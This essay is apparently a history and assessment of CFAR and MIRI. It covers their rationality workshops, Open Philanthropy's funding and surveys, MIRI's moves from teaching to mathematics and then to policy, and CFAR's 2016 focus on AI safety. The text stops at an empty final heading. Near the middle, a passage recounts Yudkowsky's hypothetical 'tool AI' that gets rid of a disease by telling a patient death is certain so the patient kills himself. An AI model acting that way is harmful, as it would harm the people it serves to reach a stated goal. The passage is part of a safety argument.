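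Many of the newer recruits came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that CFAR and MIRI began running together in 2018. About half of the material was on rationality and half on AI safety. Twelve participants had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops were partly responsible for nine of these. Three of the twelve had since left.

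MIRI (2019) said that the people it hired or gave job trials typically came from these workshops, which were free and lasted four and a half days. It had run eight that year and planned ten for 2020. An employer that keeps paying for a recruitment method probably finds it useful, and this is better evidence than a grateful participant's guess. But it suggests only that the workshops helped MIRI find and assess candidates, not that they brought people into AI safety work. MIRI's newest staff included two people who had worked at OpenAI and one who was already an independent researcher on existential risk, so these three were already familiar with AI.

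CFAR guessed that career changes made up only about half of its impact, and that the rest came from better reasoning about existential risk, technical education and useful friendships. It admitted that the evidence for these other effects was harder to assess. It also said that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should think less of CFAR's impact.

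### Why Open Philanthropy paid, and stopped

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CFAR in 2016, it was mainly interested in the workshops' ability to bring people into effective altruism or strengthen their ties to it, rather than in better reasoning for its own sake. It cited the Future of Life Institute and the recruitment of MIRI researchers as plausible examples of success. After evaluating MIRI's work, it substantially lowered its estimate of the value of those recruits, though it remained quite unsure. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI.

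Open Philanthropy based its view of the Future of Life Institute on conversations with CFAR and on Tegmark's comments. Its view is therefore only partly independent of CFAR's own account, and its agreement with the case study adds little evidence.

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $1 million over two years. According to *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement, and Open Philanthropy would judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers.

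Open Philanthropy's next grant to CFAR was its last for general support. The $375,000 "exit grant" was enough to run CFAR for about a year, and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* dates it to February 2020. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant gives no reason for the exit. Given what it had said in 2018, Open Philanthropy may have been disappointed by the evidence on careers, but it could also have changed its priorities or lost confidence in CFAR. It still funded some rationality teaching, giving CFAR $700,000 in 2022 for its summer programme for mathematically gifted school students.

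### A survey that didn't start with CFAR

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, after the exit grant. It covered 217 people whom Open Philanthropy and its advisers had picked because their careers seemed especially promising. Most of them worked, or were interested in working, on the long-term future, in areas such as AI risk and pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy asked them what had most increased their expected positive impact on the world.

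This survey was a fairer test than CFAR's because respondents weighed CFAR against everything else that had influenced them. They named their four most important influences without a list to choose from, and fewer than 16 of the 217 named CFAR. CFAR still ranked fourth among the organisations, writings, discussion groups and individuals named, because the answers varied so much.

Open Philanthropy also asked people to rate 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. Across all the measures, Rose put CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and the website LessWrong. The second tier did as well as the top group on some measures and worse on others. The top group included 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

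Yudkowsky's writings were also in the top group. This is awkward for CFAR, because much of its curriculum comes from those writings, which are free to read and seem to have influenced these people more reliably than the workshops did. But the rankings didn't adjust for cost or reach, and far more people can read an essay than attend a workshop, so a workshop could still have had a larger effect on each person who went.

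The survey's results also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when its name was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people had to think of influences themselves. CFAR's alumni survey had asked directly about CFAR, so people probably gave it more credit than they would have in answer to an open question.

Most of the influences people reported date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey largely missed CFAR's early years, including the founding of the Future of Life Institute. It also provides little evidence about failures, because anyone whom a workshop had put off working on AI risk altogether was unlikely to be invited. Organisations and writings associated with rationalists tended to get more negative responses than others, even from people who had stayed in the field.

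## Should an organisation founded to work on AI spend its effort teaching rationality?

The Singularity Institute had a good reason to teach rationality while it could find almost nobody to do research with, but that reason became much weaker once CFAR could do the teaching. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities around existential risk and clear thinking. It then left the classes to CFAR, changed its name to MIRI and concentrated on mathematics. Ten years later, its leaders had lost most of their hope in research and turned to persuading governments and the public.

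### Why Yudkowsky stopped to write about thinking

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute turned in about 2003 to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals fit what people want.

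Yudkowsky turned to teaching people how to think because hardly anyone joined in the AI research. In a 2011 interview, he joked that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete for donations with a charity for kittens with rare diseases. To see why the research might matter more, a donor has to know about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as strongly about a small problem as about an enormous one, and ask how much good the next dollar would do. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences to supply this background, so they were partly preparation for an argument about AI. He said the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began writing them, though he gave no figures.

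The essays took time away from research. In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, Yudkowsky said he had managed one decent season of work on Friendly AI in the previous year, between the end of his regular blogging and the start of a book on rationality. He and his collaborator, Marcello Herreshoff, worked every other day because Yudkowsky couldn't be productive on the problem two days running. Yudkowsky also said that he couldn't do more than one thing at a time, and that nothing gets done unless someone works on it full time.

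Yudkowsky knew of nobody who could take over if he died. An institute that depends so heavily on one person has a strong reason to look for a second. The Sequences took about three years to write, but they would have been worth the delay if they attracted even one researcher as good as Yudkowsky who then stayed for ten years.

The book is harder to defend. Yudkowsky told the same readers that this was "crunch time for the entire human species", and that people couldn't justify putting something they happened to enjoy ahead of Friendly AI. Yet in 2011 he planned to finish the book, and then study mathematics for at least a year, before returning to research. The book would probably have brought in fewer new researchers than the essays had, because anyone could already read the essays for free, though it might have reached people who don't read blogs.

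His evidence that the essays made people think better was an anecdote. He had recently watched a group discuss a difficult problem, and the people steeped in LessWrong had tried to understand it and break it into parts, while the others immediately proposed complicated policies. He didn't say whether the LessWrong readers had found a better answer.

### The institute's work in 2011

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. His notes describe an organisation that spent about $500,000 a year on a wide range of projects (Karnofsky, 2011). Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Vassar, then the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. Salamon and her colleague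 Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and two research fellows were preparing work for a conference on general AI.

The organisation also ran a programme for visiting fellows, which cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows spent some of their time on Friendly AI and some on why nobody has seen any aliens. So the organisation did some AI research, but the founder and the president were both mainly working on other things.

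That summer the institute ran a week-long camp on rationality and then a ten-week one, which replaced the usual fellows programme. The Singularity Institute's *Rationality Boot Camp* promised training in mindfulness meditation and "Rejection Therapy", which means making requests you know people will refuse. In *Rationality, Singularity, Method, and the Mainstream*, someone speaking for the institute defended the camp by arguing that the real goal was to make the world better and Friendly AI was only a "sub-goal", so it would be unwise to put all their effort into it. Most causes are sub-goals of making the world better, but this argument would justify an AI institute in doing almost anything worthwhile, including Vassar's work on nutrition.

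By August the Singularity Institute's leaders had decided that someone else should run the camps, and in their *Strategic Plan* (2011) they proposed moving the teaching to a new organisation so that they could focus on Friendly AI. They planned to keep the community around the teaching, which they called "a critical source of funding and talent", and to continue recruiting on LessWrong, which had more than 100,000 visitors a month. They would also continue the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about 1,000 people and had begun to make a profit. If fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish the books and then return to research. Another $500,000 a year would pay for two more full-time researchers, prizes for solving important problems, and a two-week summer programme for exceptional young mathematicians.

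Readers of LessWrong supported the change for several reasons. One argued that most people will never do anything connected with AI research, so improving their reasoning was a fine goal for some other organisation. The same reader added that the institute's donors expected it to spend their money on AI. A commenter on the plan's announcement worried that if the teaching went well, every major city might have a self-funding rationality programme, and running them could take up all the institute's attention.

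### If they are so rational, what have they achieved?

In 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but argued that writing well about rationality doesn't prove you are rational, just as writing well about basketball doesn't prove you can play. Karnofsky thought the best evidence would be impressive achievements, such as a successful company, a prestigious award or a clear innovation, and that the institute's people had fewer of these than you would expect from anyone qualified to train others. Yudkowsky had set the same standard, warning readers not to define a rationalist as anyone other than the person who ends up with the most of what they value.

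The argument matters for AI because overconfidence might harm the institute's work. People who believe they reason better than everyone else can dismiss disagreement as poor reasoning. They may then hire only those who share their assumptions, and trust untested theories too much. Karnofsky thought some of this was already happening.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's activities didn't match its goal, since its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI. If they expected better reasoning to eventually bring more support for their mission, it was even more important to check that their own views came from better reasoning, and nobody seemed to be checking. He doubted their competence in ordinary matters too. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from the institute, whose budget that year was $541,080.

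Karnofsky also expected the institute's research to be useless or harmful. He thought switching on a Friendly AI would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought it would be safer to build a "tool", which works out a plan and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, than an "agent", which carries the plan out. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. If these estimates were right, moving staff from teaching to research would have been no improvement. He advised donors to keep their money in a fund for other work on existential risk.

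### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that many of the objections were correct, especially those about past competence, and said that comprehensive changes were under way. In a longer reply, he admitted that the institute's people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. They had told each other that one reason to start CFAR was that they needed to become more rational themselves.

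Muehlhauser did not accept that achievement is a good test of rationality. Psychologists use "rationality" to mean reasoning well from your evidence and goals, and Muehlhauser read their studies as showing that it predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky thought the link would be strong among people as advantaged as the institute's supporters, but Muehlhauser replied that the studies were already of privileged Westerners. A reader suggested that the tests in those studies measure the wrong thing. For example, they measure whether spinning a wheel affects someone's guess at the number of African countries in the United Nations, but this kind of error isn't anyone's biggest problem. Someone whose guess is unaffected may still organise their work badly, and the reader thought Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding that kind of mistake.

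A better answer to the basketball comparison is that a good coach doesn't have to be a good player, because we judge coaches by whether their players improve. By that standard, the institute needed evidence about its students more than it needed a prize-winning staff, and in 2012 it had very little such evidence. Its people could also easily have tested their own judgment in the US government's forecasting tournament, which was already taking volunteers. Karnofsky would have found a good score there hard to dismiss.

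Karnofsky had suggested a more ambitious test in the 2011 interview. If the institute had unusual insight into AI, he said, it could develop something useful and harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff were wary, because publishing anything that helped people build general AI could work against their mission. Their concern was reasonable, since a translation program was not obviously harmless even in 2011. Nobody could have known it then, but in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a better way to translate text.

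Muehlhauser explained the gap between the institute's goals and its activities by saying it had concentrated on building a movement because it couldn't yet form a serious research team. Forming one would take at least a few million dollars a year, and a group of people concerned about AI risk large enough to include a few outstanding mathematicians. This is a good reason to start with recruiting. But there is always another useful person to recruit, so an organisation that starts this way needs to decide beforehand how much money and how many people will be enough.

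Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) dealt only with tools and agents, and left the argument about rationality to others. Yudkowsky argued that a tool powerful enough to be useful would have its own dangers. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program searches for the answer that will produce that result. It might tell the patient, accurately, that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. He argued that spotting such problems in a mathematical design takes years of practice, so the world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, just as it needs specialists in choosing charities. This was a strong argument for research, but it also supported leaving rationality workshops to others.

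Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity. He rejected this argument, and the institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they did too. The argument also does not help in choosing between teaching and research, since both have at least a tiny chance of saving the world.

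### One organisation or two?

The institute had proposed the split the year before, so it was not a response to Karnofsky. The split was complete by April 2013. MIRI (2013) announced that it had gone from three activities (research, rationality training and the Singularity Summit) to research alone. CFAR now ran the training, and Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Summit, though MIRI still helped to produce it.

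The most obvious advantage of separating MIRI and CFAR was specialisation. Yudkowsky could do only one thing at a time, and the people best at proving theorems are not necessarily the best at running workshops. The split also made each organisation easier to judge. Karnofsky had replied to Muehlhauser that an institute with a narrow mission can promise particular results and be criticised when they don't appear, whereas one that aims broadly to reduce AI risk, and is building a community for now, has to ask donors to trust its general ability. After 2013, donors could ask MIRI for theorems and CFAR for evidence about its alumni.

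Donors could also, in principle, choose between CFAR and MIRI. Someone who liked the classes but thought the fear of AI was silly could give to CFAR, and someone with the opposite views could give to MIRI. This mattered less in practice because most of CFAR's money came from people worried about AI.

The staff were not very separate either. Salamon, who went on to lead CFAR, had worked at the institute since 2008, and Muehlhauser had been an instructor at the first camp. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser still listed pilot projects in outreach and "community building stuff" among the work of MIRI's staff. An outsider could reasonably have seen the two organisations as one group. This is a problem for a teaching organisation because students who come to learn to think may suspect that their teachers have already chosen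 the conclusion. Sharing people also makes each organisation less likely to tell the other it is wrong.

The split still seems to have been right, mainly because MIRI could keep most of the benefits of the teaching without running it. CFAR later helped MIRI hire several researchers. If the institute had closed the camps in 2011 with nobody to take them over, it would have had more time for research but perhaps fewer people to do it.

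### Why mathematics?

MIRI gave two reasons for doing less public outreach. It wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with prestige that MIRI couldn't match.

MIRI had also considered several kinds of research. Papers explaining the risk had been useful, but a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom would soon cover much of the same material. Research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could do about it now, was valuable, but very few people were able to do it, and academics often rejected its assumptions. But a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it will help save the world. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

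One of the problems came from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose that a formal system can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. So a system that could prove this statement for every P, and in that sense show that its own proofs are reliable, could prove anything, including 0 = 1. This is a problem for a self-improving AI that must prove a new version's reasoning is sound before accepting it. If the new version reasons in the same way as the old one, the old one can't prove this.

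Research of this kind was cheap to try. MIRI held its first workshop in November 2012, where four participants developed a new logic that uses probabilities to get around a related theorem about truth. It expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, so Yudkowsky's 2011 salary of around $80,000 would have paid for about sixteen. Before hiring more people, MIRI preferred to run several small workshops of different kinds to find out which produced the most mathematics.

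This partly answered Karnofsky's complaint that the institute avoided feedback. Other mathematicians could now check whether a proof was correct, though not whether it would make AI any safer. In the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky had criticised academics for choosing problems that reliably lead to publications, like someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. The same criticism applied to MIRI, which chose mathematics partly because it was easier to fund and to interest academics in. MIRI defended the choice by saying it hoped to turn the vaguer problems into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

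### What became of the research

In 2014 MIRI reported that events since the previous April had increased its confidence in the new direction, and that it would cut outreach further. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new set of research projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, by then its executive director, wrote that this second programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

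They spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up their views. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and politicians and the public became much more willing to discuss extinction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI's new chief executive attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked everyone for their probability of doom.

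MIRI therefore announced in 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's greatest advantage in the longer run, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and the heads of AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader who welcomed the change asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge would be any good at politics.

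MIRI's more recent work follows from this decision. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, according to the reference article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and by July 2026 MIRI was collecting pledges for its march on Washington. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that Yudkowsky was writing popular books instead of advancing the theory. Thirteen years later a popular book was one of MIRI's main contributions, and the years of writing about rationality had probably been good practice for it. Unlike the Sequences, which were meant to help readers reach their own conclusions, the new book argues for a conclusion stated in its title.

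### Choosing a focus without a score

It isn't clear that MIRI should have started campaigning in 2013, because nobody could then show a senator a chatbot, and MIRI had good reason to think that Oxford and Cambridge would get a better hearing. The research failed, but that doesn't show it was a bad choice. A project with a 10% chance of solving a problem that could kill everyone may well be worth doing, even though nine out of ten such projects will fail.

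A fairer criticism is that MIRI doesn't seem to have said in advance what would count as failure. In 2013 it had a sensible plan to find out which workshops produced the most mathematics, but no comparable plan to test whether the mathematics was helping. There was no such plan for the Sequences either, and Yudkowsky judged them by the institute's growth and by how people behaved in one discussion. Nobody could have measured the effect on the chance of extinction, but MIRI could have named earlier signs, such as how many new researchers the essays would attract in three years or which problem the theorists should have solved by 2016, and agreed to reconsider if those signs didn't appear.

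By MIRI's own account, its main focus changed in about 2003, 2006, 2013, 2017 and 2023. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that changes of direction were one reason they had so little to show. Yudkowsky, for example, had stopped work on a programming language called Flare after deciding that it was the wrong problem. Each change may have been right, but an organisation that keeps changing direction never builds up much of a record, so its supporters have to judge it by its reasons instead of its results. Refusing to change can be worse, as Kahneman's colleagues found when they spent eight years on a textbook that nobody used. MIRI's leaders at least still had the money and staff to try something else when they admitted that their research had failed.

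MIRI can count its campaign's readers and pledges within weeks, so it will learn whether people are listening sooner than it could have learned from any theorem whether AI was becoming safer. But 100,000 people could march on Washington without any government agreeing to stop, so MIRI also needs to decide how long to keep collecting pledges if an agreement gets no closer.

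## Should an organisation that teaches rationality commit itself to AI safety?

An organisation whose staff care mainly about AI should say so, but it shouldn't judge its classes by how many students come to share that concern. CFAR announced in December 2016 that it would focus on AI safety, and its supporters argued about whether this was wise. Salamon later concluded that wanting to win people over to AI safety had made CFAR's teaching worse, and in 2025 she restarted the workshops without that aim.

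The announcement partly undid the division of labour that MIRI and CFAR had completed three years earlier, because CFAR would now also focus on AI.

### The case for choosing a cause

Salamon wanted CFAR to have a mission simple enough for staff and outsiders to understand. She compared the change to Muehlhauser's reform of the Singularity Institute, which had replaced "chaos" with a clear structure that made it easier to turn effort into progress. Staff with a single aim may still disagree about whether a new class deserves a month of work, but they can agree to judge it by whether it would help people make AI safe.

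Salamon also thought CFAR should be honest about what its staff wanted. Valentine Smith and Julia Galef had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, one that doesn't favour any social problem over others when it teaches or recruits. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), published nine days after the announcement, Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" with both of them. She blamed poor planning rather than deviousness, like telling a friend you'll finish a project by Tuesday and then failing to.

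Effective altruists have had a similar argument about their own movement, whose organisers had always, to some degree, counted it as a success when someone took up a career in AI. A discussion called *the soul of ea is in trouble* includes the claim that focusing openly on AI is therefore more honest. Someone objected that this begs the question, because if the organisers really wanted people to do the most good, whatever that turned out to be, it mattered that people could work out the answer for themselves. The objection applies to CFAR too. Honesty is a good reason to disclose a preference, but CFAR could also have weakened the preference by hiring leaders who cared about other things.

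A commitment to AI also gave CFAR a way to choose its students. It could first identify the people whose improved reasoning would help AI safety most, then work out which of them it could teach. They could include people in policy or management who would never do technical research. When a reader asked about this group, the answer was that CFAR would love to train them.

None of these reasons favours AI over other causes. A reader asked why CFAR hadn't chosen nuclear war or totalitarian government, and Salamon promised to explain in a later post. Her main argument in the announcement was that AI safety needed good collective reasoning more than it needed supporters. That would make CFAR useful to AI safety, but it doesn't obviously justify CFAR working on that cause alone.

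CFAR also planned to change less than many readers thought. Its ordinary workshops would continue and would probably get about as much development time as before, partly because Salamon valued an independent rationality community and partly because CFAR needed the fees. She had originally added a note that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", but deleted it after a reader said that the framing mattered a lot. Another reader had misread the title, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, as saying that AI safety was the new focus. (It's hard to blame them.)

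### What CFAR promised to keep

Several people told Salamon that they too thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that this was why CFAR should stay neutral. They argued that an open focus on AI might put off the more varied participants the field needed. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon promised to keep much of what they valued about neutrality.

CFAR promised to give students all the information they would want, even if its staff thought some of it was misleading or might lead to the wrong conclusion. It would try to introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion, and let them develop their own values and arguments whichever side they ended up on. One reader gave the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat would be tempted to mention only the evidence for high taxes and heavy regulation. Under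 CFAR's promise, they would have to mention everything relevant, or perhaps even pick out the evidence that a libertarian would find credible.

CFAR's most demanding promise was not to do anything that would work less well if people knew the thinking behind it. Suppose an instructor arranges for an undecided guest to sit next to a charming AI researcher at every meal. If the guest would give those conversations less weight after learning about the seating plan, the plan breaks the promise.

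A reader who liked these commitments agreed that staff shouldn't pretend to have no opinions, but thought CFAR itself should take as few positions as it could, to make the promises easier to keep. This was good advice, because the promises mostly covered how instructors treat students during a workshop, and gave much less guidance on which guests to invite back or which classes to keep. By Salamon's later account, those decisions caused much of the trouble.

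### Would a cause bend the methods?

The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first rationality camps in 2011. The lawyer imagined CFAR's staff holding an official view that AI risk was the most important cause, teaching people who worked on it, and spending their evenings with friends who agreed. The staff would be very tempted to develop and promote only the kinds of reasoning that supported this view. Students would get the best thinking tools among those that encourage work on AI risk, rather than the best overall. Even if everyone involved was honest, CFAR might also miss techniques that only people who think differently would discover.

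The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some courses for AI researchers, but objected to it running only those. Suppose CFAR runs two seminars a quarter for AI researchers and two for the public, then switches to four for AI researchers. It gains two seminars for AI researchers, but no longer learns anything from people with other interests. The lawyer thought that this loss would outweigh the gain, and that the switch would therefore increase the risk from AI.

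The main reply was that committing to AI safety would help people coordinate. For example, a researcher might be willing to spend a year on half of a problem only if a colleague is sure to do the other half. People can make plans like this if they are all dedicated to AI safety, all know that the others are, and know that the others know it. But if CFAR presents itself as neutral, the researcher can't be sure that the colleague won't leave to work on global poverty. The person who made this argument admitted that the benefit would be hard to quantify, but was sceptical of anyone confident that it was small. They added that if CFAR gave up its neutrality, some outsiders might take AI safety more seriously.

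This is a good argument for giving AI safety researchers somewhere to meet, but it doesn't answer the lawyer's point. When everyone in a class agrees about AI, nobody is likely to notice if the class works only on people who agree.

One reader of the announcement proposed a thought experiment that could help settle the matter. Two copies of CFAR start with the same staff, one devoted to rationality in general and the other to AI safety. After two years, each writes a curriculum for the other. If the copy devoted to AI wrote a general course as good as the other copy's, the lawyer's worry would look exaggerated. Nobody could run this experiment, but CFAR could have asked some instructors with no interest in AI to develop classes separately, then compared the results.

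### Progress that nobody can measure

The lawyer also complained that AI risk has no measure of progress that a layperson can read. People who work on global warming can check the average temperature, and so can anyone else. Someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead knows they aren't doing a good job. If CFAR trained all the best experts, and they learned to see it as a source of wisdom, there might be few people left who were able to accuse it of failing.

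Someone replied that existential risks are urgent, and important enough to work on even with great uncertainty and no obvious feedback. They suspected the lawyer saw these risks as a luxury, and would sympathise more with CFAR's staff if they felt the urgency. The lawyer did sympathise, and said they wouldn't ask anyone who longed to work on AI risk to teach general classes instead. But they thought that developing rationality and teaching AI researchers interfered with each other, and that separate groups should do the two jobs.

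The lawyer's argument is stronger. Urgency is a reason to work on AI, but not to use AI as the test of whether a class on reasoning works. CFAR could have tested its classes on problems with quick and clear answers, then taught the ones that worked to AI researchers.

They also disagreed about what CFAR had achieved. The lawyer had hoped for rationalist tycoons, Olympians, mayors and DJs, whose obvious success would attract more resources. Five years later, the lawyer saw young engineers who had become perhaps 10% to 20% more productive, some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party, and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could judge until it was too late. Another reader answered with a list of start-ups, the growth of effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute's success in raising money for AI safety. These are impressive, but they mostly came from people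 meeting each other and provide little evidence about whether the classes improved anyone's reasoning.

### Sceptics and a second organisation

The participant who had enjoyed the May workshop but doubted MIRI's research said CFAR's separation from MIRI was part of the reason for going, even though the two shared staff and an office. They were also uncomfortable being associated with AI safety, which had a terrible image among their friends. Another reader expected CFAR to find it harder to attract people to the Bay Area, where they had tended to "come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk).

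The reply was that the people who still came would be more relevant to AI safety, which might be an improvement. That may be true if CFAR is a recruiter. But losing sceptics strengthens the lawyer's first objection, because they are the people most likely to notice when an exercise leads everyone to the same conclusion.

On a debate page called *cfar should explicitly focus on ai safety*, someone thought the focus was worth trying because CFAR could limit any damage to its name. If the name became toxic, the same people could start a new programme under another name, and the public might not remember or care who they were. This might well work, but it would be odd to do after changing the mission for the sake of honesty.

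A more popular suggestion was to have two organisations. A reader pointed out that when GiveWell's staff became interested in new kinds of giving, they created Open Philanthropy as a separate organisation without changing GiveWell's direction. CFAR could likewise carry on as before while a new group worked on reasoning about AI. The reader thought the general organisation should keep CFAR's name, because the name was worth more to it than to the new group, and that splitting would probably be easier early on.

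Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or capable staff for a good separate rationality organisation. But she said Galef was about to start a small project called Convergence, which would run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. The project would take no position on AI, though it would start as part of CFAR.

Salamon was probably right that a neutral organisation would have struggled to raise money, because most of CFAR's money came from people worried about AI. Some donors disagreed. One had stopped making modest donations because of the new focus, and offered to give more than before to any organisation that was really neutral, but another intended to keep giving to CFAR.

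### Persuasion as the measure of success

Salamon came to agree with much of the criticism, and her later account is harsher than most of what the critics wrote. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she writes that she used to be scared about AI risk all the time. She tried to take an interest in the people at her workshops, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She thought the guests most worth her attention were those who might do good work on AI safety, meaning people who were strong in mathematics or computer science and thought somewhat as MIRI did. She also valued people who might donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about people who were good at making things or had research habits that CFAR lacked.

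She thinks she and other leaders passed these tastes on to the alumni, who also became narrower. Funding encouraged this too. AI-risk donors gave largely because CFAR recruited for MIRI, and effective altruists were less put off by the $3,900 fee because they had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. Many guests therefore arrived wanting CFAR to change them, and some of the staff wanted to change them for much the same reason.

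Salamon writes in *Comment reply* (2022) that she had hoped wanting humanity to survive would keep CFAR's classes to techniques that worked, because others would be no help. But finding out whether a technique had helped with AI safety took far too long. CFAR could tell much sooner whether the technique had moved people towards careers in AI safety, impressed them, or made them more likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon sincerely wanted to help people think rather than persuade them, and said so often, but she frequently chose techniques according to whether they produced people who looked likely to help with AI risk.

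A commitment to AI safety could distort CFAR's teaching even if every instructor is honest. If CFAR tries twenty versions of a class and keeps the five after which participants worry most about AI, some of those five may have helped people see a real danger more clearly, while others may just be good at wearing down their doubts. Both kinds increase worry, so CFAR can't tell them apart by counting worried participants.

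Salamon's main example is internal double crux, a technique that applies double crux to a disagreement within one person. In a 90-minute exercise, guests talked with themselves about whether AI risk was real. One side was the argument they could put into words, and the other was what they actually expected to happen. They could ask whether a word like "AI" meant anything definite to them, and they were supposed to continue until they had a view that both sides accepted.

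The idea for the technique came partly from how people read mathematics. Someone can check each step of a proof, accept the theorem, and still not see why it has to be true, so they go back and forth over the proof until the theorem seems obvious. But Salamon featured the technique prominently in the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and the summer programme for MIRI mainly because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

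Salamon now suspects that the technique often helped people argue themselves out of feelings that were right. She used it with someone she calls Bob, who had burned out while working on AI safety and was worried about going back. After the session Bob was no longer very worried and returned to the work, but burned out badly again about a year later. Salamon has several similar stories, which suggest to her that people used the technique to convince themselves of things they already had a motive to believe.

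Another problem with the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops was that Salamon managed the impression they made on guests. MIRI kept much of its research secret, so she wanted guests to judge it by the quality of the thinking they saw at the workshop. She avoided asking basic questions about neural networks, and often kept her opinions to herself if they might look foolish, or if they contradicted MIRI's and were probably wrong. She also chose some of the classes partly to make the staff look competent. She calls this a minor and fairly normal kind of deceptiveness, which seems fair. But guests who knew about the practice would have been less impressed, so it fails the test she set for CFAR in 2016.

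### Alec's question

Salamon describes a related problem in *Narrative Syncing*. Alec, a composite of several workshop participants, asks her which careers would help with AI risk. In one version of the conversation, she says she isn't really sure, recommends that he develop his own view of the problem, mentions a few groups that are hiring, and warns that she knows of no ready-made career that is guaranteed to help. Alec is frustrated and wonders why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organisations. Alec is satisfied, but Salamon feels vaguely dirty.

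She eventually decided that Alec really wanted to know which careers would lead MIRI and its friends to see him as a committed member of the group, rather than to get information about AI. She uses "narrative syncing" to mean statements mainly meant to get people to think or talk about something in the same way. "We don't shout around here" is an example when someone says it to set a rule, but "It will probably rain tomorrow" isn't, because saying it doesn't affect the weather.

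It's fine for a group to set rules, such as when to meet. Salamon objects to rules that people mistake for facts, or that someone disguises as facts. Alec may believe that an expert has predicted that machine learning will help, when he has only learned what the group approves of. Other people may also hide their doubts because disagreeing would seem disloyal. If Alec asked again, Salamon would tell him that the group tries not to have an approved answer, and give her own opinion as one that might change.

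This is a problem for the coordination argument from 2016. People who want to rely on each other's commitment to AI safety need a way to tell who is committed, and a list of approved careers would be a very convenient one. But once the list exists, newcomers like Alec have a reason to follow it whether or not it's right, and they stop providing independent evidence about what would help.

CFAR's claims about itself similarly affected how it dealt with criticism. Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she used to feel she had to claim that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way. If someone publicly argued that it should do something differently, she thought she had to make the change, refute the critic, or reduce such criticism in future, for example by releasing less information. She feared that even a few vocal critics would destroy the staff's morale. This may partly explain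 why CFAR was so slow to publish its research.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

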